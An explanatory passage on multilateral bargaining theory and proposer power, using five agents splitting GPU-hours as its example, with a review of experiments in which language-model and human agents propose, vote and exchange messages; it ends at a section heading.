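A higher chance of proposing can even reduce an agent's expected share. In a game with only two rounds, the last proposer takes everything, so an agent will vote for a first-round proposal that gives it a share of at least δ times its chance of proposing in the second. If A has a 22% chance of proposing in each round and the others have 19.5% each, A needs 44 hours to vote yes and each of the others needs 39, so no other proposer will seek A's vote. A can then expect about 38 hours, compared with 53 for each of the others. Baron and Ferejohn noted that the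 most likely proposer can end up worst off in this way. In the example, the disadvantage disappears once A's chance of proposing passes 28%.

### When the agents know who proposes next

Announcing the next proposer early gives the current proposer far more power, even if the draw is fair. Suppose the company still picks every proposer at random, but announces each one a round in advance. A is proposing now, and everyone knows that B will propose next if the vote fails. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) proves that A then gets all 250 hours in every stationary equilibrium.

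With only two rounds, B would take everything in the last one, so C, D and E would get nothing by voting no. A needs two of their votes and can get them by offering two of those agents a tiny share each.

Without a last round, let λ be the smallest fraction that any proposer keeps in any stationary equilibrium. If A's proposal fails, B will keep at least λ of what is left. C and D can therefore expect at most 1 − λ between them, and A can buy both votes for δ(1 − λ) or less. The same reasoning applies to every proposer, so each one keeps at least 1 − δ(1 − λ), and the smallest fraction must satisfy

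λ ≥ 1 − δ(1 − λ)

This simplifies to λ ≥ 1, so the proposer keeps everything. The result holds for any δ below 1. Ali and colleagues show that it also holds when the agents differ in patience or in their chances of proposing.

The agents only need to rule out as many possible next proposers as a proposal needs votes, here three, rather than know exactly who comes next. When they can rule out fewer, the first proposer still gains. Under Ali and colleagues' formula, it gets an average of 170 hours if the agents can rule out nobody, 183 if they can rule out one agent and 214 if they can rule out two. When two are ruled out, A keeps 235 hours if both are potential partners. If A is one of the two, it has to give hours to an agent that may propose next in return for its vote, and it keeps 181.

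Predictability has this effect only if the proposer doesn't need the next proposer's vote. In the two-agent game, A also knows that B will propose next, but A needs B's consent, and the split is nearly even when both are patient. A unanimity rule protects the next proposer in the same way. A's position would also be weaker if B could commit in advance to an equal split, because C, D and E would then have a reason to wait and would reject A's offer.

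A known order of proposers can also turn an agent's apparent strengths into weaknesses, as in this example from *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025). Three agents bargain for at most three rounds, with no penalty for waiting, and two votes pass a proposal. A proposes first, then B, then C. Suppose they are dividing 100 hours, with fallbacks of 20 for A, 30 for B and 40 for C. In the last round, C would offer A 20 hours for its vote and keep 80. In the second round, C would therefore hold out for 80 hours while A would accept 20, so B would give A 20 and leave C with nothing. C gains nothing by refusing A's first proposal, so A can keep all 100 hours and still get C's vote.

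C has the best fallback and makes the last offer, so B would have to offer it a large share to win its vote in round two. B would therefore leave C out. An agent must reason backward through several steps to see this. In laboratory games of this length, first proposers kept less than half on average.

### Competing for the right to propose

If proposing is worth so much more than being a partner, agents have reason to spend resources on becoming the proposer. They might use computing time to draft plans or lobby whoever controls the draw. *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition* (Yildirim, 2006) adds such a contest to the Baron–Ferejohn game. The prize is the difference between what an agent keeps as proposer and what it expects to receive if another agent proposes.

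In the simplest version, an agent's recognition probability is its share of everyone's total effort. An agent that provides 30% of the effort has a 30% chance of proposing. Economists call this a *Tullock contest*. Fu, Wu and Zhu (2024), in *Orchestrating Organizational Politics*, set out a general form of the model. For identical agents whose effort has a constant unit cost, their equations imply that the contest burns this fraction of the resource:

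1 − 1/(n − δ(q − 1))

In the example, this is 71% under simple majority. The five agents spend effort worth 176 hours competing over 250 hours, so each can expect a net gain of about 15 hours instead of 50.

The contest also makes the final split more unequal. Refusing a proposal now leads to another round of wasteful competition, so a partner will accept about 12 hours instead of 40. The proposer keeps 226 hours, which gives every agent a stronger reason to compete. The agents would waste 80% of the block if the proposer needed nobody else's vote, but 44% under unanimity, because giving four other agents a share leaves less for the proposer.

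Yildirim showed that total effort among identical agents always falls as the number of required votes rises. This need not hold when agents differ. In an example from Fu and colleagues with one impatient agent and three more patient ones, total effort is 3.0000 if the proposer decides alone, rises slightly to 3.0011 if it needs one other vote, and falls to 2.5116 under unanimity. When one other vote is needed, the other agents all seek the impatient agent's vote because it accepts a smaller share. The patient agents are then less likely to be chosen as partners, so they have more reason to compete.

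The timing of the competition also matters. In *On the (In-)Efficiency of Unanimity in Multilateral Bargaining with Endogenous Recognition*, Quérou and Soubeyran (2010) let agents compete for the right to propose once at the start instead of before every round. When the agents differed slightly in patience, majority rule could waste less than unanimity. In the working-paper version of the original model, Yildirim found that under majority rule, more patient agents spend more and propose more often but can end up with less than impatient ones.

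The best voting rule also depends on whether the effort is wasted. Yildirim counts it as a social cost, which favors unanimity when agents are alike. Fu and colleagues assume effort benefits the organization, as when managers work harder to win a promotion. They find that a designer who can also adjust the terms of the contest should let the proposer decide alone, since this makes the prize as large as possible.

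In the GPU-hours example, computing time used for lobbying is lost, but if the agents pay the company for the right to propose, the company receives the money. Ali (2015) models such a sale as an auction before each round, in which every agent pays its bid and the highest bidder proposes. If five identical agents bid in the same way, they can expect no net gain, because bidding nothing must be as good for an agent as any other bid it might make. An agent that bids nothing can at best become a partner, whose share is only δ times what an agent can expect from a new round. An agent's expected gain can equal a fraction of itself only if it is zero, so on average the company receives bids worth the entire block.

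## How AI agents propose and vote in groups

In theory, the proposer keeps 170 of the 250 GPU-hours if three votes are enough, and 90 if it needs all five. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published study in which AI agents play this game, where the proposer is drawn at random, the vote is immediate and the resource shrinks after each failed vote. The evidence comes from related games, the closest of which has a proposer and a vote but allows only one try. In others, agents trade, haggle or form teams without voting on a division.

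### One proposer and two voters

Fuad Ali (2026) ran the closest test in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. A language model played three representatives, each instructed to get the most points for its own group. One representative had the sole right to make the final offer, and then all three voted on it. If the offer failed, the game ended and every group received its fallback, so voters only had to compare the offer with their fallback.

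The first study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a menu of eight plans. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one plan would have left all three groups better off than their fallbacks. Ali ran each game under both voting rules and with two versions of the messages the agents could see, which gave 24 final votes per rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each made one group lose points. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups.

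The majority deals look like minimum winning coalitions. A proposer needed one vote besides its own, and it won that vote with a plan that left the third group worse off than it would have been with no deal. This is how proposer power works in the theory, although we can't tell from the number of deals how much the proposers gained.

Under unanimity, proposers failed to use that power. A proposer that needs every vote can still choose the best plan for itself among those that everyone would accept, so the theory predicts immediate agreement under either rule. Instead, 22 of the 24 final votes left everyone on the fallback. Neither of the other two representatives suggested the compromise in any counteroffer.

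Even so, a group that mainly feared a loss did better under unanimity. Across all 18 games in the study, including six without a conflict, the worst-off group received about five points more on a 0-to-100 scale under unanimity than under majority rule.

### The compromise that never reached a vote

Ali then cut the menu to four plans and switched to Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from Alibaba. All of these games required unanimity. In one of them, the groups faced these payoffs:

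| Plan | Proposer's group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Second group's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The second group's representative publicly asked for the plan that gave 51, 58 and 60 points, but the proposer offered 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no because the offer was nine points below its fallback, and everyone got the fallback.

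The proposer's own group therefore received 41 points when it could have had 57. The other compromise would have paid every group more than its fallback, so all three had a reason to vote for it, and it is the subgame perfect outcome. It pays the proposer six points more than the requested plan, which either of the other groups would have chosen as proposer. Being the proposer is thus worth only six points in this game, but under majority rule the proposer could have had its 77 points with the third group's vote.

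In the final experiment, two copies of the proposer faced each of 60 such games. Both saw the payoffs, the other group's request and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw a count of how many groups would gain from each plan. The offers were:

| Plan offered | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's favorite, at another group's expense | 54 | 29 |
| The plan that the other group requested | 4 | 17 |
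| The compromise that pays the proposer more | 2 | 14 |

Without the counts, the proposer chose its favorite plan in 54 games and lost the vote every time. The counts raised the number of deals that benefited everyone from 6 to 31. This increase of 42 percentage points has a conservative 95% interval of 19 to 59, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The resulting level is still poor, because two of the four plans benefited everyone and a proposer that picked at random would have offered one of them half the time. Only 14 of the 60 proposers with counts made the offer that theory predicts.

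The 17 who offered the other group's plan were not necessarily being generous, because both compromises had a count of three. As Ali points out, a proposer could succeed by choosing any plan marked "three", without working out how anyone would vote.

The voters made no mistakes. They passed all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose rejected the other 83. But this is weak evidence of how well other models vote. Voters saw a direct comparison of their own payoffs, and Ali had admitted this model to the experiment partly because it rejected every losing offer in a screening test.

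Proposers seem to have trouble anticipating the vote. Ali returned to the earlier GPT-4.1 games and asked for new final offers, in some cases telling the proposer how many groups gained, reminding it of the votes needed, and instructing it to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. With this help, the proposer chose the compromise in 9 of the 12 unanimity games with a conflict, compared with 1 of 12 under the standard instructions. The groups did not vote on these new offers, so they are not agreements. GPT-5.4 made a similar error about the last round in the Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had reported that GPT-4 had similar trouble carrying its play over from a game with a single offer to one in which the second player makes the last offer.

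Researchers can accidentally hide a proposer's weakness at winning votes by giving it advice in the prompt. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiate over several rounds, and a proposer suggests a complete deal for the others to vote on. The prompt tells the proposer to consider how the others have voted, which of its own favorites it could give up with little loss, and which deal could pass. This advice might make a proposer look much better at winning votes than it would without it.

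Ali's evidence has limits. It comes from one author, each study used the same model in all three roles, and the agents chose from a fixed menu with known payoffs. They could not invent a split or wait for a better offer, so the game has no continuation value. Ali tested the counts with real votes on only one model and only under unanimity. He also designed each study after seeing the results of the previous one, without a statistical correction for the whole series. Both models are now much less capable than the best current models.

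### Choosing partners when the shares are fixed

A proposer under majority rule also has to choose which agents to offer a share in return for their votes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, studied how GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 agents sort themselves into teams. Each team's value was its members' combined skills minus a coordination penalty that grew with team size, and every member expected an equal share. They measured how often the agents reached a *Nash-stable* arrangement, in which no agent would rather belong to a different team.

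With ordinary prompts, 41.8% of the arrangements were stable. Asking the models to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%, and a prompt that led them through comparing the possible teams raised it to 73.2%. A greedy matching rule that uses no game theory achieved 52.1%.

Part of the difficulty is that the models could not reliably tell similar options apart. Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 consistently picks the better team only if the teams' values per member differ by more than about 0.15. In their worked example, each agent would get 0.10 in a team of two and 0.02 in a team of three. That difference of 0.08 is too small for GPT-4 to pick the pair reliably.

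Since every member gets an equal share, nobody can offer a partner less in order to keep more, so these results don't show whether agents use proposer power. In the GPU-hours game, agent A's only reason to care which two agents it includes is that one might accept fewer hours than another, and equal sharing removes that reason.

### Proposals that give too much away

Ali's proposers asked for more than the voters would accept, but language models in another three-player game asked for too little. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program written for the game.

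Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player had private values for the other colors, between 10 cents and $1. Players took turns proposing trades of one color for another, three turns each. If both other players accepted, a random draw picked which of them traded. The people received their gains in real money.

The special program was a *Bayesian agent*. It kept a probability for every combination of values the other players might have and ruled out combinations that didn't fit their answers. On its turn, it proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

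In the version with three colors, groups of Bayesian agents achieved 80% of the best possible total gain, GPT-4o groups 62%, groups of people 59% and Gemini groups 42%. The difference between GPT-4o and people was too small to be meaningful, but they traded differently. People mostly proposed swapping similar numbers of chips, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, up to five for one. Many of these proposals would have gained the proposer little, and some would have lost it money. The other models usually accepted them.

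Suppose you and another player both value green chips at 50 cents, but you value blue chips at 90 cents and the other player values them at 20 cents. If you offer 5 green chips for 10 blue ones, you gain $6.50 and the other player gains 50 cents. If you offer 10 green chips for 6 blue ones, you gain 40 cents and the other player gains $3.80. Both players gain from either trade, but in the second one you give up nearly all the benefit of being the proposer. The language models leaned toward the second kind of offer, so they failed to use their power as proposers.

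The Bayesian agents did use it. They tended to ask for more chips than they offered, and others often refused, but they lost only that turn when this happened. In a game where every delay shrank the resource, they would lose more from each refusal.

Qian and colleagues warn that more aggressive opponents could exploit agents that concede so readily. Their experiment did not test this, because every group consisted of players of one kind, so Bayesian agents never played with GPT-4o agents. The totals above are each group's combined gains. To improve the models' play, the researchers also had them draft several proposals and choose among them, but this made little difference.

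Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may not share the habit. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students in cases from a negotiation course. In the supply-chain test, Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming most of the profit rather than by making a concession. But this evidence does not establish a general shift toward tougher proposals. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* tested language models in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Some choices maximized the proposer's profit, some resembled people's choices, and others gave the responder a strikingly large share. The choices also varied with the amount of money and with whether the opponent was a person or an AI.

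### When one agent is more capable

A better negotiator can find a deal worth more in total, and it can also take more from the other side. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) measured both effects in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and up to ten agents. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided together which projects to fund. The researchers measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a site where people pick the better of two anonymous answers.

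More capable models raised the total value of deals but also took more from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play happened within the range of current frontier models. Both effects can occur in the same deal. Suppose two weak agents would split an 80-point deal equally. If a stronger agent replaces one of them, finds a deal worth 100 points and keeps 65, the remaining weak agent gets 35 instead of 40.

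The total can grow this way when agents value items differently, because each item can go to the agent that values it most. If a GPU-hour is worth the same to every team, moving hours between teams doesn't increase the total. A capable agent can then increase it only by helping the group agree sooner, and anything else the agent gains comes out of the other teams' shares.

The effect of capability differences also depended on the game. Zhang and colleagues found that these differences disrupted treaty bargaining less than the other two games. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), reports somewhat different results, with the clearest signs of exploitation in item division and diplomatic agreements. In project funding, the agents mainly struggled to coordinate when money was scarce. The thesis judged the first two games against Nash's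 solution, and the third against a rule that charges each agent according to how much it benefits. The treaties and diplomatic agreements are probably the same game, and if so, the results for it are not yet settled.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that greater capability no longer brought steady improvement when the agents' interests conflicted strongly. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help it either. With more than two agents, the thesis reports preliminary signs that stronger models keep their advantage and sometimes increase it, by forming coalitions or steering the group toward an option that stands out.

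In Liang and Xu's supply-chain test, agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the best possible profit, before subtracting the cost of delay. More capable models captured more of this profit, but the split depended mainly on which company had made the model. Some of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues may come from differences between the games, since the supply-chain test always had two sides with fixed roles. On either account, a more capable model does not automatically produce a fairer split, and *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) makes the same point about scaling up models in general.

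None of these studies isolates proposer power. They show that some agents get larger shares because of their ability or their maker, rather than their turn to propose.

### Losers who did not notice

Anthropic studied agents of unequal ability in Project Deal, a market where they traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. It ran four parallel versions of the market, only one of which determined the goods people actually exchanged. In two versions, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

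People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Opus sold 44 items in one mixed market that Haiku sold in the other, and got an average of $3.64 more for them, a large difference when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Across all completed deals, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These two estimates may overstate the effect somewhat if Opus was also better at choosing which deals to pursue.

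The employees saw little difference in fairness between Opus's deals and Haiku's. They rated individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, these averages are weaker evidence of equal fairness than they seem. Haiku did worse in both roles, so deals that were unfair to it as a buyer and deals that were unfair to it as a seller could cancel out in the average.

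The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku, the weaker agent, in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. A split this uneven could easily arise by chance, but the sample is too small to show that they were indifferent.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on the number of sales or on prices. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they started with higher asking prices, and the difference that remained after accounting for this was too small to distinguish from chance.

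Project Deal doesn't show whether agents use proposer power, because no agent had an exclusive right to propose. On their turns, agents could post items, make offers and respond to others' offers. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and sold it for $35. Opening demands may explain part of the gap between the two models, but one ruby is weak evidence.

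### The first offer to arrive

Some agents can gain an advantage just by being fast. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents represented businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. An assistant could search for businesses, ask about prices and services, and pay for an order that a business proposed.

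All the models tested strongly favored the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Under ideal search conditions, models could come close to the best possible outcome for customers, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew.

This resembles proposer power, since a business gains by making its proposal first, but the cause is different. In the voting game, a responder accepts a small share because refusing would leave it with less on average. A shopping agent that takes the first offer may miss a better one by not waiting. The business would lose its advantage if the agent compared offers.

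The effect is also larger than in bargaining between two agents. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, making the first offer changed the buyer's share by little more than a percentage point. The responder in those negotiations had only one possible partner and could answer with a counteroffer, whereas an assistant in a market can accept the first proposal before considering anyone else's.

If the five teams' agents could submit proposals at any time instead of waiting for a draw, the same bias would favor whichever agent wrote fastest. The company could collect all the proposals before showing any. This should remove the advantage of speed, although the agents might still favor the proposal listed first.

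## What messages that cannot be checked can change, in theory

In most of the tests with AI systems, the agents could write to each other as well as make offers, but the two bargaining models include only proposals and responses. Adding cheap talk to the voting model changes nothing if everyone knows what the others will accept. If they don't know, talk could help the proposer a lot, but the voters have reason to lie.

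### Promising to accept less

In the running example, the proposer must offer an agent 40 hours to win its vote, so it keeps 170 and leaves two agents with nothing. Suppose A is the proposer, and D, worried about being left out, privately promises to vote yes for 30. If A believes this, it offers D 30 hours and C 40. D then votes no, because it can expect 40 hours if the proposal fails. B and E, who would get nothing, also vote no. The proposal fails, and A can now expect 40 hours instead of 170.

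A can foresee all this, so D's promise doesn't get D into the coalition. Agranov and Tergiman use this argument to show that the game with messages has the same single stationary equilibrium as the game without them. Claiming to need more than 40 hours doesn't help D either, because D would still accept 40.

The messages could still affect which two agents A includes, since A must offer any of the four the same share to win its vote. But the messages don't change that share if every agent remains equally likely to be included.

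The argument assumes that A knows D's reservation share is 40, so D has no private information to reveal. It also assumes stationarity, meaning that no agent treats D differently in the next round for having broken its word.

### Talk that everyone ignores

Talk can fail even when the speaker knows something useful. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker might as well write anything, and if the messages have nothing to do with what the speaker knows, the listener is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk* that such an equilibrium always exists.

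They consider this prediction absurd in some cases. In their example, an employer has a demanding job that suits an able applicant and an easier job that suits a less able one. Only the applicant knows her ability, and she would be happiest in the job that suits her. She has no reason to lie, and the two share a language, so she should tell the truth and the employer should believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim.

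Farrell and Rabin use two tests of whether a message is credible. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. A statement about what the speaker will do is *self-committing* if the speaker has a reason to follow through once the listener believes it. D's promise to accept 30 hours is not self-committing, because D does better by voting no once A believes it.

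### When interests partly coincide

A speaker can sometimes be believed if it stays vague. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model of this case, which lies between full honesty and babbling.

Suppose a manager sets D's allocation without a vote. D's job needs somewhere between 0 and 100 hours, with every number equally likely, and only D knows the number. The manager wants to give D exactly what the job needs, while D wants 10 hours more. Each wants the allocation as close as possible to its own target.

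D can't credibly report an exact number. If the manager believed the number, D would add 10 hours to it. If the manager subtracted 10 to correct for this, D would add 20.

But D can credibly report whether it needs more or less than 30 hours. The manager then gives 15 hours for a small need and 65 for a large one, the middle of each range. If the job needs exactly 30 hours, D would like 40, and both allocations miss that by 25. If it needs less than 30, D prefers 15 hours, and if it needs more, D prefers 65, so D tells the truth. D could still exaggerate a small need, but only by too much to be worthwhile.

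If D wants *b* extra hours instead of 10, the same calculation puts the dividing line at 50 − 2*b*. The line reaches zero at *b* = 25, and D's messages convey no information at that value or above. When interests are closer, D's messages can distinguish more ranges, up to three at *b* = 5 and seven at *b* = 1.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the speaker reveals only a range. They also showed, under further assumptions, that if the two sides use the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better as their preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

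An agent bargaining over a fixed block of hours has a stronger reason to exaggerate, because it wants as many hours as it can get, regardless of how many its job needs. Its messages can be credible only if asking for too much can hurt it. Asking for too much can hurt it under majority rule, because the proposer can offer hours to a different agent to get the vote it needs.

### When reservation shares are private

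Baranski and Kagel (2015) point out in *Communication in legislative bargaining* that people in earlier experiments differed considerably in the share they required to vote yes. A proposer therefore couldn't tell who would accept the smallest share, and messages might have helped the proposer find out.

Suppose a proposer has 90 GPU-hours to divide and needs one of two other agents' votes. Each voter is equally likely to accept 30 hours or insist on 45, and only that voter knows which. Voters might differ because some expect to get more from another round than others do. If the vote fails, the proposer can expect 27 hours.

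Without messages, the proposer could offer one voter 30 hours. It would then be equally likely to keep 60 hours or fall back to 27, for an average of 43.5. Offering 45 hours always works and leaves the proposer with 45, so it offers 45.

If both voters truthfully report what they will accept, the proposer keeps 60 hours when at least one of them accepts 30, which has a three-in-four chance of happening, and 45 hours otherwise. It keeps 56.25 hours on average, which is 11.25 more than it would without messages.

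But the voters may not want to be honest. The table shows what each kind of voter can expect if the other voter is honest, the proposer believes both, and ties are broken at random.

| Voter's reservation share | Claims 30 | Claims 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| 45 hours | 33.75 | 11.25 |

A voter that claims 30 has a three-in-four chance of getting the offer. It always gets the offer if the other voter claims 45, and gets it half the time if the other voter also claims 30. A voter that claims 45 has a one-in-four chance, because it gets the offer only if the other voter also claims 45 and it wins the tie. So a voter that would accept 30 does better by claiming 30.

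A voter that insists on 45 hours does better by lying. It claims 30, gets the offer three times out of four, and votes no. If refusing is worth 45 hours to it, it gets 33.75 hours on average by lying, three times what it would get by telling the truth.

Every voter then claims 30, so the proposer learns nothing and goes back to offering 45. Partial honesty fails too. A voter that insists on 45 gets the equivalent of 45 hours whenever the proposer chooses it, either by accepting the offer or by refusing it, so it will send whichever message is most likely to get it chosen.

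The lie can benefit the voter even if refusing is worth much less. Suppose the voter rejects 30 hours because it finds the split unfair, although it expects only 27 from another round. It still gets 20.25 hours on average by lying, compared with 11.25 by being honest.

Competition between the voters makes this lie profitable. A lone voter that insists on 45 would gain nothing by claiming it would accept 30, but one that would accept 30 could get 45 by exaggerating. When there is a rival, voters are tempted to understate their demands instead. Baranski and Kagel had noted both possibilities, and participants in their experiment sometimes named a low share and then voted no.

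### Penalties and proof

Honesty returns if a voter that insists on 45 faces a penalty for telling the lie worth at least 22.5 hours, the difference between 33.75 and 11.25. For example, the company might fine agents whose claims later turn out to be false.

A fine for breaking a promise makes voters accept the share they claimed, even if the claim was false. Suppose a voter loses 20 hours if it claims 30 and then rejects 30. Refusing is now worth only 25 hours to a voter that would otherwise insist on 45, so it accepts the 30. It still claims 30, because otherwise the proposer would choose its rival. The messages don't reveal which voter is which, but the proposer can now offer 30 to either one and keep 60 hours, more than the 56.25 it would get from honest messages.

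The voters as a group lose whatever the proposer gains. One of them gets 45 hours without messages but 30 with reliable promises, so the voters would be better off if none of them could talk.

Proof can also make a message credible, but the message is then no longer cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. If a voter in the example could prove that it would accept 30 hours, it would do so, because the proposer would otherwise assume that the voter insists on 45. A voter that insists on 45 couldn't produce the proof, and the proposer would get its 56.25 hours.

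### Keenness to trade

A buyer and a seller can have reason to talk honestly even when doing so weakens the speaker's bargaining position. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies messages about how keen each side is to trade. A seller that admits it is keen can expect a worse price but a better chance of a sale. This is worthwhile for a seller with much to gain from trading but not for one that would gain little at the lower price, so the two have reason to send different messages.

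Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, found a similar pattern in millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8 to 12% lower than other items but were 15 to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round prices to signal that they would take less for a quick sale.

In the 90-hour example, a voter gives up nothing by pretending to be keen. If it rejects a low offer, it gets another round, which may be worth as much to it as the best offer it could hope for. A seller that rejects a low offer, by contrast, may end up without a sale.

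### Veto threats and debate

Talk can also be informative when agents bargain over a policy rather than a quantity that everyone wants more of. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) models a proposer who doesn't know the preferences of a chooser who can veto its proposal. The chooser speaks first. In the informative kind of equilibrium, its message reveals only which of two groups its preferences fall into, and the proposer responds with either its own favorite policy or a compromise.

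The chooser only ever vetoes the compromise. A chooser that would veto the proposer's favorite has nothing to gain by inviting it, so the chooser always accepts the favorite when it is offered. But the proposer learns from a threat only that the chooser wants something different, not how different, so the compromise may not go far enough for the chooser to accept.

Voting adds competition to this problem. In 1990, David Austen-Smith published a model of debate among committee members with private information. *Rhetoric in legislative bargaining with asymmetric information* (Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models three legislators who decide on a policy and divide a budget. One of them, the chair, proposes both together and needs one other vote. Everyone knows which policy each legislator prefers, but only that legislator knows how much money would make up for a worse policy.

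In the equilibria studied, at most one legislator's messages are informative, and they can only signal "fight" or "compromise". In one example, the current policy is 0 on a numerical scale, the chair wants −1, and the other two legislators want −0.2 and 0.5. If the legislator at −0.2 signals a compromise, the chair proposes −0.6 and gives it 0.12 of a budget of 1. If it signals a fight, the chair proposes −0.4 and keeps the whole budget. This legislator likes −0.4 exactly as much as the current policy, so it loses nothing by signaling a fight, and the proposal passes.

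The two legislators can't both send informative messages, because each would be worse off than under the current policy if the chair made a deal with the other. Each therefore wants to send the message most likely to get it included in the deal, whatever its preferences. The voter that insists on 45 hours lies for the same reason.

As a result, the chair can do worse with two possible partners than with one who has a veto. Chen and Eraslan give an example in which the chair's payoff is 0.656 with one other legislator. Adding a second stops the informative talk and lowers the payoff to 0.642 or 0.648, depending on the second legislator's preferences. The loss is at most about 2%, but a second possible partner could not hurt the chair if the chair knew everyone's preferences.

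These messages work because the chair can trade policy against money. If the legislators voted on the two separately, their private information would make no difference. The GPU-hours game has only hours to divide, so a proposer has no equivalent of the −0.4 policy to offer.

### Settling on one of several outcomes

Agents can also use talk to coordinate when a game has more than one equilibrium, even if they have no private information. Suppose A and B must simultaneously demand either 40 or 60 of 100 hours, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. One equilibrium gives A 60 hours and B 40, and another gives A 40 and B 60. If only A can speak, it can announce that it will demand 60. If B believes this, B does best by demanding 40, and A then does best by demanding 60 as announced.

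If both agents announce 60, the messages cancel out. Farrell and Rabin expect such conflicts to waste some of the gains from coordination. But they cite a result by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least as much in every plausible equilibrium as it would get in the other's favorite equilibrium. Here that minimum is 40 hours, which an agent can secure by giving in.

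In the five-agent vote, C, D and E might agree to reject any offer below 60 hours. Even if D plans to accept 40, it would like C and E to believe that it will hold out, because A would then need D's vote more. D's promise to hold out is therefore not self-signaling, and in the stationary equilibrium D would accept the 40 hours.

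## What people do when they may talk before a vote

In theory, the proposer in the five-agent game keeps 170 of 250 units whether or not the players can exchange messages. When students played this game for money, proposers kept far less than that if the players couldn't talk, but came much closer to 170 if they could write to one another before the vote.

### Proposers who ask for too little

In the experiment by Frechette and colleagues on amendment rules, groups of five divided $25. When no amendments were possible, proposers kept $9 or $10 in the last five rounds, although the equilibrium share was $17. Behavior was closer to other predictions: proposers got more than their partners, and over time most of them began leaving two members with little or nothing.

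In *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, Baranski and Morton (2020) collected the data from all majority-rule experiments on the Baron–Ferejohn model through 2018 and found much the same pattern. Minimum winning coalitions were the most common outcome, proposers demanded more than the others, and most groups agreed on the first vote. In groups of three, proposers got about the same share on average regardless of the discount factor, although in theory it should matter.

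Practice moves people toward the equilibrium, but not far. Frechette and colleagues tried to speed up learning by running 25 rounds and adding a graduate student who followed a computer program. The student voted yes only when offered at least the equilibrium share, and as proposer kept $15 and gave two partners $5 each. Proposers then kept $12 on average, and part of the increase came from the student's own proposals. Agranov and Tergiman had 30 students play the 250-token version 30 times without messages. In the last 15 games, proposers kept 105 tokens on average, about the same as the 106 kept in groups that played only 15 games.

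Proposers ask for little because voters often turn down small shares. Frechette, Kagel and Morelli argued in 2005 that the average voter requires roughly what the theory predicts, and that proposers offer more because voters differ. Suppose each possible partner has an 80% chance of accepting 40 tokens and would certainly accept 60. Offering 40 to each of two partners would leave the proposer the predicted 170, but both partners accept only 64% of the time. If a failed vote leaves the proposer with an average of 40, this offer is worth about 123 tokens. Offering each partner 60 leaves 130 for certain. A proposer who keeps 130 is therefore doing as well as possible against these voters, despite keeping less than predicted.

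Baranski and Kagel mention other explanations. People may start from an equal division and only partly replace it with strategic thinking as they learn. They may also misjudge the random draw. For example, a voter who has not proposed yet might feel that their turn is due and hold out for more.

### A chat window

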